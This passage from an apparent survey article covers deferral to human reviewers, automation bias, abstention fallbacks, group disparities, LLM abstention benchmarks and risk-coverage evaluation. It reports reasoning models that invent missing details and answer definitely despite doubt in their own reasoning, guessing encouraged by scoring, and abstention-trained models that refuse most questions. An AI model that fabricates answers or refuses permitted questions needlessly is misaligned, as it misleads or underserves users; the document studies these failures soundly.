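The site should send the local-news reviews to a moderator but not the possibly sarcastic ones, even though the model is much surer about the local-news reviews. Both the model and the moderator are close to guessing when a review may be sarcastic. Sending 100 of these reviews to moderators would cost 5 in their time and lead to 48 errors instead of 45.

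*Predict Responsibly* gives a medical example in which a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse. The model should then make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

Real deferred cases can be this hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that detects animals in wildlife camera photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. In the study, 198 people recruited online then judged 80 deferred images. Without seeing the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

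If those rates hold for all the deferred images, people would get about 60% of them right, two percentage points more than the model. Volunteers who had labelled the project's images earlier were about 96% accurate on a broader sample. They were different people, but the gap suggests that reviewers' average accuracy may be a poor predictor of their accuracy on the cases a system defers.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

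Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together:

1. Collect training cases that each have an input, a correct label and a person's decision.
2. Add one output to the classifier, "defer", alongside the labels.
3. Train with the loss −log s(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer), where s is the share of probability that the classifier gives to an output.
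4. In use, defer whenever "defer" has the highest share.

Suppose a review has a 60% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative, and the moderator would be right 80% of the time. A perfectly trained classifier divides each of these numbers by their sum, 1.8, so it outputs 0.33 for "positive", 0.22 for "negative" and 0.44 for "defer". The review goes to the moderator because the moderator has an 80% chance of being right, while the classifier would have a 60% chance if it answered "positive".

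A simpler approach trains the classifier first, then trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compares the two models' confidences. This can work if both models are flexible enough. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where it fails because the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes. The data contains two groups. No straight line can separate the classes in the larger group, but the expert gets them all right. The smaller group would be easy for the classifier to learn by itself. If the classifier is trained without the expert's decisions, it is fitted to both groups at once and probably does badly on both. Training it with those decisions lets it learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

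*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) notes that human decisions typically exist for only a small sample of training cases. The correct labels must also come from a source other than the reviewer. If a site treats its moderators' tags as correct, the moderators will appear to make no mistakes, and the system will learn that deferring always helps. *Predict Responsibly* suggests pooling decisions from many people, which makes data easier to find but fits the deferral rule to an average reviewer rather than the one on duty.

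The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses a diagnostic model's confidence scores, clinicians' past decisions and the true diagnoses to learn which scores should send a case to clinicians, without retraining the model. On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These results come from past records, so they assume that clinicians would have made the same decisions if they had worked with CoDoC.

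Some studies of deferral don't include a reviewer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports removing about 80% of errors by deferring 25% of the pixels in images of the retina, but counts errors only on the pixels the model keeps. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 pixels wrong. After deferral, it would get 15 of the 750 pixels it keeps wrong, so its error rate would fall from 10% to 2%. If a reviewer then got 20% of the other 250 wrong, that would add 50 errors, for a total of 65, only 35% fewer than without deferral.

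### When reviewers change

A deferral rule learned from last year's decisions goes out of date when reviewers leave, gain experience or get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

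Mou and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, to decide which cases to defer. The network receives the reviewer's result on the last deferred case that someone has checked. They tested it on small photographs with three simulated reviewers, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real annotators. It raised the combined accuracy of model and reviewer by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a rule that ignored time.

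Most of this gain came from learning the usual pattern of each reviewer's session. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. The simulated reviewers' accuracy depended only on the time and not on the image, which is an important departure from reality. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers instead, but with 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

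A rule that tracks reviewers' performance gets data only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it will have no data to show when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to find out. They also warn that managers could use the performance records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

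### Knowledge or one opinion

The best number of reviewers depends on the type of uncertainty. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the reviewer supplies knowledge, and a second and third reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, each reviewer supplies one opinion from a range. Assuming that reviewers judge independently, the table shows how often a majority of them reaches the correct answer in the first situation, and the answer most readers would give in the second.

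| Number of reviewers | Each reviewer is right 90% of the time | Readers would split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73% |

Three moderators nearly eliminate mistakes on the dialect reviews. On a review that divides readers 60–40, a majority of nine moderators would still side with the minority more than a quarter of the time. Using one moderator per case is also unfair. If two people publish posts this contested and different moderators judge them, the posts get different decisions 48% of the time.

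A larger panel is useful for measuring opinion, for instance to report that six in ten readers found a review positive. If similar cases should get the same decision, someone with authority can write a policy, such as "count lukewarm reviews as neutral". Moderators should then agree more often because they apply the policy instead of their own interpretations, and the builder can relabel the training data to match.

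The site can also record the disagreement, for example by tagging the review "mixed", and train the next model on the share of readers who chose each label. When one moderator has to decide a contested post alone, any appeal should go to a different person, who should judge the post before seeing the first decision.

### Which outputs experts should label

The distinction between knowledge and opinion also affects which cases a company pays experts to label. Many companies use a language model as a judge to grade the outputs of other AI systems, and experts label only a few of them. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes choosing those few by epistemic uncertainty, and reports that this removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty.

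The judge predicts how experts would divide among the possible labels, and the method counts this prediction as a number of imaginary labels. That number, called trust, depends on how reliable the judge has been on similar items. Suppose the judge predicts a split of 70–20–10 among three labels, and the trust is five. The prediction then counts as 3.5, 1 and 0.5 labels. If five experts all choose the second label, the totals become 3.5, 6 and 0.5, and the estimated split becomes 35–60–5. The epistemic score is the information expected from one more label, as in BALD. It generally falls as labels accumulate.

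Lail tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 human labels. The pairs started with zero to ten visible labels. Each rule then picked a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and Lail measured how much closer the estimated label splits came to the real ones.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic score | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
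| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

The figure of 83% is correct, since 15.0 is 83% more than 8.2. But total uncertainty was a weak baseline, because it did no better than random choice. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the epistemic score, and the difference of 0.7 could easily be chance. The judge was about equally reliable on all the pairs, so the epistemic score mostly reflected how many labels each pair already had. A company in the same position could sort its outputs by label count instead of computing the epistemic score.

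Lail had also planned a different main comparison, using a closely related score that removed 12.7 units of error. That score's advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive. The units measure the distance between estimated and real splits, not the number of wrong verdicts. A total of 15.0 units over the 311 chosen pairs is about 0.05 per pair, on a scale from 0 to 2.

A second experiment supports the method more strongly, though in an artificial setting. The judge predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions that varied in how much they revealed. The epistemic score correlated 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with how unpredictable the dice were. However, the method was given the level of detail in each description, which is a better clue to the judge's ignorance than most companies have. The judge's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when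 the description gave no information about the die and 15 when the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

### Showing or hiding the model's prediction

The builder has to decide what the reviewer sees. People tend to follow a model's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. In the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues varied whether participants saw the model's prediction and whether they knew the model had deferred. The model was right on exactly half of the chosen images. The figures for a visible prediction are approximate because they come from the paper's averages.

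| Accuracy of participants | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think that being told about the deferral made people concentrate harder, though they didn't measure time or effort. Showing only the prediction reduced accuracy to 41.9% on images the model had got wrong, well below chance. It raised accuracy on images the model had got right, but by less, because people already tended to agree with the model on those.

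The same message had a worse effect in a hospital setting. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians first decided three cases alone. They then decided six more with an AI system that either showed all its predictions or replaced the harmful ones with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the predictions marked as harmful, about 89% of which were wrong:

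| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed that it wasn't one. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions.

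The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. In an exploratory analysis, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so training might help.

This result undermines the assumption, behind CoDoC's figures and most other simulations of deferral, that reviewers are just as accurate when they know a case has been deferred to them. If clinicians were right 62% of the time in past records but are right only 55% of the time once the system tells them it is deferring, the router will send them cases that a 58% accurate model should have kept. A builder should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on cases deferred through the real interface.

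The largest of the radiology experiments also suggests hiding uncertain predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their answers closer to the model's and made them about 4% slower, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the model confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain.

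Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated those predictions as independent evidence. The model and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so if the same shadow leads both to the same error, their agreement adds no new evidence. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who can't see its output. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists, not confirmed diagnoses.

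AI support can still help reviewers in other settings. In the Córdoba breast-screening trial, it helped radiologists read the exams the software had rated as riskiest, whereas the evidence for hiding predictions concerns cases where the model is unsure.

Clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate, reducing their average distance from the specialists' opinion by 4%, so giving the reviewer extra facts may help more than showing them the router's prediction. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to choose both an expert and one source of information to buy for that expert. A weaker expert can become the best choice if an inexpensive document would correct most of their mistakes. Training requires every expert's unaided answer on every case, but answers with extra information on only some cases.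 Collecting these answers is still expensive when the experts are people rather than models.

### Queues, fatigue and lost practice

A reviewer can be accurate and still be too busy to help. Suppose moderators can decide an average of 500 reviews in an eight-hour day. In a simple queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals):

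| Reviews deferred per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 250 | 2 minutes |
| 450 | 10 minutes |
| 490 | 48 minutes |
| 510 | No stable average; the backlog grows by 10 reviews a day |

Going from 450 to 490 deferred reviews adds 9% to the workload but makes each review wait five times as long. A small distribution shift that raises the model's uncertainty can therefore overwhelm a team that seemed to have time to spare.

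The capacity figure may be too high if the site measured it on ordinary cases, because deferred cases can take longer to review. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of the wildlife photographs would reduce the monthly work from 302 hours to 3. They assume ten seconds for every image, although they say that easy ones take only one second. At one second for each easy image, the original work is about 33 hours, and the hardest 1% of images takes more than 8% of that time.

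Moderators may also tire faster if they see only hard cases. The site can mix in the automated reviews it already selects at random for its audit. These include some easier cases and help moderators remember what an ordinary review looks like.

Reviewers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. If the same happens to radiologists, automating some cases would slowly make them worse at the cases they still receive and less able to take over if the software fails. Regular sessions without AI would give reviewers some practice and provide a current measure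 of each reviewer's accuracy.

When staff run short, the site should rank cases by how much deferring saves per minute of review, not per case. A dialect review that saves 0.35 and takes 30 seconds should come before a contested one that saves 0.50 and takes three minutes. Sending 100 contested cases to panels of three moderators uses 300 of the day's 500 decisions.

Ranking by savings can leave some cases waiting forever, so each case needs a time limit after which the fallback applies. The ranking should also account for urgency, because reviewing an X-ray that may show a collapsed lung is much less useful a day later. Some cases should get human review whatever their rank, because the law entitles the person concerned to human involvement.

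### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and many medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

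Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Builders should check the dates in the text now in force.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a decision is exempt because of a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

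This right doesn't depend on how unsure the model was. If a lender automatically refuses applicants in the low-low group, Article 22 covers those refusals most clearly, even though the router doesn't send them to a reviewer. The lender needs to give these applicants a way to reach a person and set aside staff to handle their requests.

A decision can still count as automated under EU data protection law even if a person reviews it. European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token review doesn't count. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

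Critics argue that such rules can protect organisations more than the people affected. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems seem acceptable. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difficulty of oversight, since wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points even though the clinicians were free to ignore the predictions.

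An organisation can test whether its reviewers have real control by checking how much time they have for each case. A moderator who decides 500 cases in eight hours has about 58 seconds for each, which may be enough for a restaurant review but not for a loan application. The organisation can also insert cases where it knows the model is wrong and count how often reviewers overrule the model. If they correct 20 out of 100 planted errors, they have approved the other 80.

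## Abstaining, and what happens to the case afterwards

When a classifier abstains on an uncertain case and no human reviews it, abstaining is only as safe as what happens to the case by default. A loan application may lapse, a reported post may stay online, or a machine may stop.

The three-action rule gives abstaining a fixed cost, β. In practice the cost varies from case to case, because many fallbacks have the same effect as one of the answers. If a lender never processes the applications its model can't score, it has refused them. Abstaining then has the same expected cost as answering "refuse", so its expected cost can't be lower than that of the best answer. Abstaining helps only when the fallback does something that no answer does, such as gaining time, limiting damage or bringing in new information.

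### Four fallbacks

When a lender refuses every applicant its model is unsure about, much of the harm falls on people who would have repaid. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses it 4, so lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 80%. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment turns down an applicant with an 85% chance and gives up an expected profit of 0.25.

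If a platform leaves reported posts online until it is sure they break the rules, the harm falls on the people those posts target. Suppose leaving a harmful post up does 10 units of harm and removing a harmless one does 1. A post with a 30% chance of being harmful does 3 units of harm on average if it stays and 0.7 if it is removed. The platform should remove it, even though the model gives a 70% chance that it is harmless. Removing every uncertain post would shift the harm to people who posted harmless ones. Hiding the post for an hour until a moderator can read it limits the damage from either mistake.

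If a factory robot stops when its camera can't rule out a person in its path, the owner loses some production, but stopping protects the worker because a motionless arm can't hit anyone. A driverless car that stops in a fast lane endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it, so steering towards the hard shoulder may be safer even if the car's reading of the road is uncertain.

Returning a patient to the ordinary pathway is often the safest of the four fallbacks, because the patient gets the care they would have had without the software. But it takes staff time and may be too slow. If X-ray reports usually take two days, an immediate but uncertain alert about a collapsed lung is better than none. The hospital may also have too few radiologists to read the returned exams if it cut its reading staff because software cleared most exams.

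### When both uncertainties are high

Mukherjee and colleagues propose abstaining on high-high cases or escalating them to an expert. The argument for abstaining is that nobody could decide such a case. But the system has only the model's estimate of how ambiguous the case is, and that estimate is least reliable when epistemic uncertainty is high. A model that was not trained on a dialect has little basis for estimating whether speakers of that dialect would agree about a review. De Jong and colleagues' test with a missing class showed that an aleatoric score can be high just because an input is unfamiliar, so a case that an expert would find clear can be classed as high-high.

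Whether to escalate a group of reviews depends on what share of them people find clear. In the earlier example, a moderator's time counts as a loss of 0.05 and a missing tag as a loss of 0.30. Escalating a review that people find clear gives a loss of 0.07 in total. Escalating one that divides readers gives a loss of 0.59, because the moderator supplies only one opinion. If the moderator has to choose a tag, escalating the whole group gives a lower loss than abstaining only when people find more than 56% of the reviews clear.

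That figure drops to 18% if the moderator can also decline. A contested review then costs 0.35, for the moderator's time and the missing tag. To estimate the actual share of clear reviews, the site could have several moderators independently label 100 random high-high reviews. If 30 were clear, escalating would cost about 0.27 per review, slightly less than the 0.30 for abstaining.

Escalating to an expert before using the fallback is most justified when the fallback does lasting harm, as refusing a loan can. The expert's answers can also serve as training labels.

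Declining at once makes more sense when delay is harmful, when experts have more useful cases waiting or when the input is useless. An expert can't read a completely black photograph, for example. Experts also can't observe future outcomes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about predicting loan defaults and reoffending, where the person who takes over an uncertain case "has no better access to the future outcome than the model".

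### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some of the people it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, then raised the confidence threshold step by step.

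Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour and the misleading cue was gender, accuracy fell for the group whose accuracy was lowest at the start. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the worst group improved more slowly than the others. When the model answered only half the cases, that group's accuracy had risen from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's had risen from 77% to 95%. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

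Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. If most of a group's remaining cases are confident errors, the group's accuracy falls. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including bell-shaped ones, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

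The table shows two invented groups with bell-shaped margins and a single threshold.

| | Share of cases | Accuracy without abstention | Share answered with the threshold | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Smaller group | 10% | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 50% | 91% |

The system answers a lower share of the smaller group's cases and gets more of those answers wrong, yet average accuracy improves by 11 points. Giving the smaller group its own stricter threshold would lower its accuracy further.

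One of the five datasets, a collection of chest X-rays, suggests how such confident errors arise. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues tried a remedy called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This made the groups' accuracies more similar before any abstention, and stricter thresholds then improved the worst group's accuracy too. But it requires a group label for every training example, and many organisations don't have those labels.

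Other remedies address whose cases the model abstains on. Models tend to be less certain about people from groups with few training records, so a single threshold leads to more abstentions for them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) mentions earlier algorithms that balance abstentions across groups. It proposes deciding a small group's cases using evidence from the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This should prevent needless abstentions if the small group resembles the broader ones, but speakers of an unfamiliar dialect may not resemble them. Balancing abstentions also doesn't balance errors. In the table's example, a looser threshold could raise the proportion of the smaller group's cases that are answered to 52%, but most of those answers would still be wrong.

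In lending, the fallback is often a loan officer who decides without the model. Sargeant and colleagues argue that most applicants then get a quick decision with AI support, while people from under-represented groups more often wait longer and depend on an individual officer's judgement. Under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender would therefore have to explain why it couldn't recalibrate the model or set thresholds by group instead.

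Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show officers the uncertain prediction with a warning flag, though they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions. The wildlife and hospital experiments on human review suggest it might not, since participants were more accurate when the system hid doubtful or harmful predictions. Neither experiment involved lending, so a lender would need to test both designs with its own officers.

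### A threshold or a trained "I don't know"

An operator can make a finished model abstain by setting a threshold, or a builder can train the model to output "I don't know" itself. The operator can change the threshold at any time, and an auditor can apply a different one to logged cases to see which decisions would change. Training builds the decision to abstain into the model's parameters, so the operator has less control over it.

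Some systems both learn when to abstain and apply thresholds. Chandrasekaran trains a model to choose between "yes", "no" and "TBD", using examples that lack enough evidence for either answer. The operator then sets a threshold for each option, and any case that meets none of them also becomes TBD. The operator can make the system more cautious without retraining it, but can't change which kinds of evidence were labelled insufficient in the training data. An auditor would have to examine those labels as well as the log.

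A trained "I don't know" can also mean different things. Chandrasekaran's TBD means the evidence doesn't settle the question. *GLiDE* bases its training targets for "I don't know" on the model's own confidence before the final stage of training, so that answer means the model lacks knowledge. A TBD case needs more evidence, but a case where the model lacks knowledge may only need a better-informed person or model to decide it.

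Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, try to distinguish missing evidence from low confidence. Their system divides a scientific claim into conditions and checks each one against published text. It can return the verdict "not enough information", and it withholds any verdict whose confidence is below a threshold. But the confidence score measures how strongly the evidence leans for or against a condition. If a claim has only one condition and the evidence leans neither way, the verdict is "not enough information" and the score is low. A strict enough threshold would therefore withhold every such verdict, even though it may be what a scientist needs to know. The paper also sets the penalty for abstaining at zero, so the best policy would be never to answer a question if there were any risk of error.

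*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two approaches directly, using three small language models and three sets of factual questions. Its main example of trained abstention is TruthRL, which gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. For each comparison, the researchers set the other system's threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

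With coverage fixed, a system can lower its error rate only by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and then withholds 300 answers, 85% of them wrong. That removes 255 errors and leaves 145 among 700 answers, an error rate of 20.7%. If training also corrects a net 35 of the remaining answers, the rate falls to 15.7%.

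TruthRL's advantage came almost entirely from better answers. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for a threshold on the model's ordinary answer probabilities. The choice of confidence score affected which questions were declined more than whether the model had learned to abstain.

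Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. All of this gain came from one of the three models, and the method did slightly worse on average on the other two, so the results are better evidence that thresholds can match trained abstention than that they beat it. Thresholds were clearly easier to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

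### Answering questions that have no answer

Language models often answer questions when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion, and others lack a necessary detail. In one, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

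The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a medical one. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than versions without it. The reasoning-trained models often made up the missing details and gave a definite answer even when they expressed doubt in their written reasoning.

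*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal signals indicated whether a problem was solvable even when their final answers did not. A separate probe might therefore catch some of these cases. Both studies are from 2025, and the models in AbstentionBench are now old, so its scores don't show how often current models abstain.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes newer figures for a different failure, in which a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

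Astra's rate of 59% is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not of the answers it gave. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and abstains on the rest, so 28% of its answers are wrong. If the second has a rate of 10%, it gives four wrong answers, so about 6% of its answers are wrong.

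### How scoring encourages guessing

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. On 100 questions where a model has a 20% chance of guessing right, guessing earns 20 points on average and abstaining earns none. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this grading gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question.

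If an error loses w points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), and otherwise abstain. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would turn the gain of 20 points into an expected loss of 60.

A score that counts only errors has the opposite flaw, because it rewards a model for not answering. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first gets only 0.05% of all questions wrong, compared with 8% for the second, but it leaves 95% unanswered. On one Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. A capable model can also guess less. Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index when Google released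 it, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

### Needless refusals

In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models were usually right to abstain when they did. But training a model to abstain can make it too cautious. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with UCPO answered only 15% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong. The original model, using a semantic-entropy threshold to decide when to abstain, got 20% wrong when it answered the same share of questions.

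People who get no answer may turn to a worse source. Suppose a model declines 100 users' medical questions, 70 of which it would have answered correctly. If 80 of those users then consult a forum that is right half the time, they get 40 wrong answers, while the model would have given only 30 across all 100 questions. The other 20 users get no answer. The model's error rate improves because it excludes these questions, even though its users are worse off.

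A partial answer can avoid some of this harm. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it explains which part of a question it can't answer. The dog's owner could learn how to calculate the dose from the dog's weight, which is safer than a made-up number and more useful than a bare refusal.

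## Evaluating the whole system

A system can lower its error rate just by declining hard cases, so a fair evaluation has to count the outcome of every case, including those the model declines. The most common measure of selective prediction covers only the cases the model answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the builder ranks the model's answers from most to least confident and calculates the selective risk at every possible cut-off. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual summary, the area under the curve (AURC), as

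AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident answers. Lower is better. The table compares two invented models on ten cases each.

| Answers accepted | Model A's newest answer | Model A's selective risk | Model B's newest answer | Model B's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 100% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | Right | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 33% | Right | 0% |
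| 4 | Right | 25% | Wrong | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 20% | Wrong | 40% |
| 6 | Right | 17% | Wrong | 50% |
| 7 | Right | 14% | Right | 43% |
| 8 | Right | 13% | Right | 38% |
| 9 | Right | 11% | Right | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 20% | Right | 30% |
| **AURC** | | **0.303** | | **0.259** |

Model B has the better AURC, even though it makes three errors and model A makes two. B's confidence is also worse at separating errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.43 against 0.50. Model A's AURC is worse because its most confident answer is wrong. That error contributes 0.293 of the total of 0.303, and its other error, on its least confident answer, contributes 0.010.

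Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, attribute the problem to dividing by the number of accepted answers, which gives an error among the first few an enormous effect. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of *all* cases that the model both accepts and gets wrong. For model A, this is 10% at the first nine cut-offs and 20% at the last. The average over all cut-offs, which they call AUGRC, is 0.11 for A and 0.18 for B, so it correctly ranks A as better. A confident error still counts for more than a hesitant one, because it is accepted at more cut-offs, but here the ratio is ten to one instead of 29 to one.

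With a large sample and accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

so it improves whenever either accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays the same. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC preferred a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC was partly penalising the method for faults in the dataset.

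*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two scores come from the same model, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC must rank them exactly as AUROC does and can't serve as an independent check. Neither area accounts for some errors being more harmful than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves but different total harm, for instance if one system's errors are false alarms and the other's are missed tumours.

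Both areas also average over thresholds that nobody will use. A builder who has chosen a threshold needs to know how well it works on new cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this as the average gap between a threshold's target error rate and its actual error rate on test data.

### Counting the reviewers' errors

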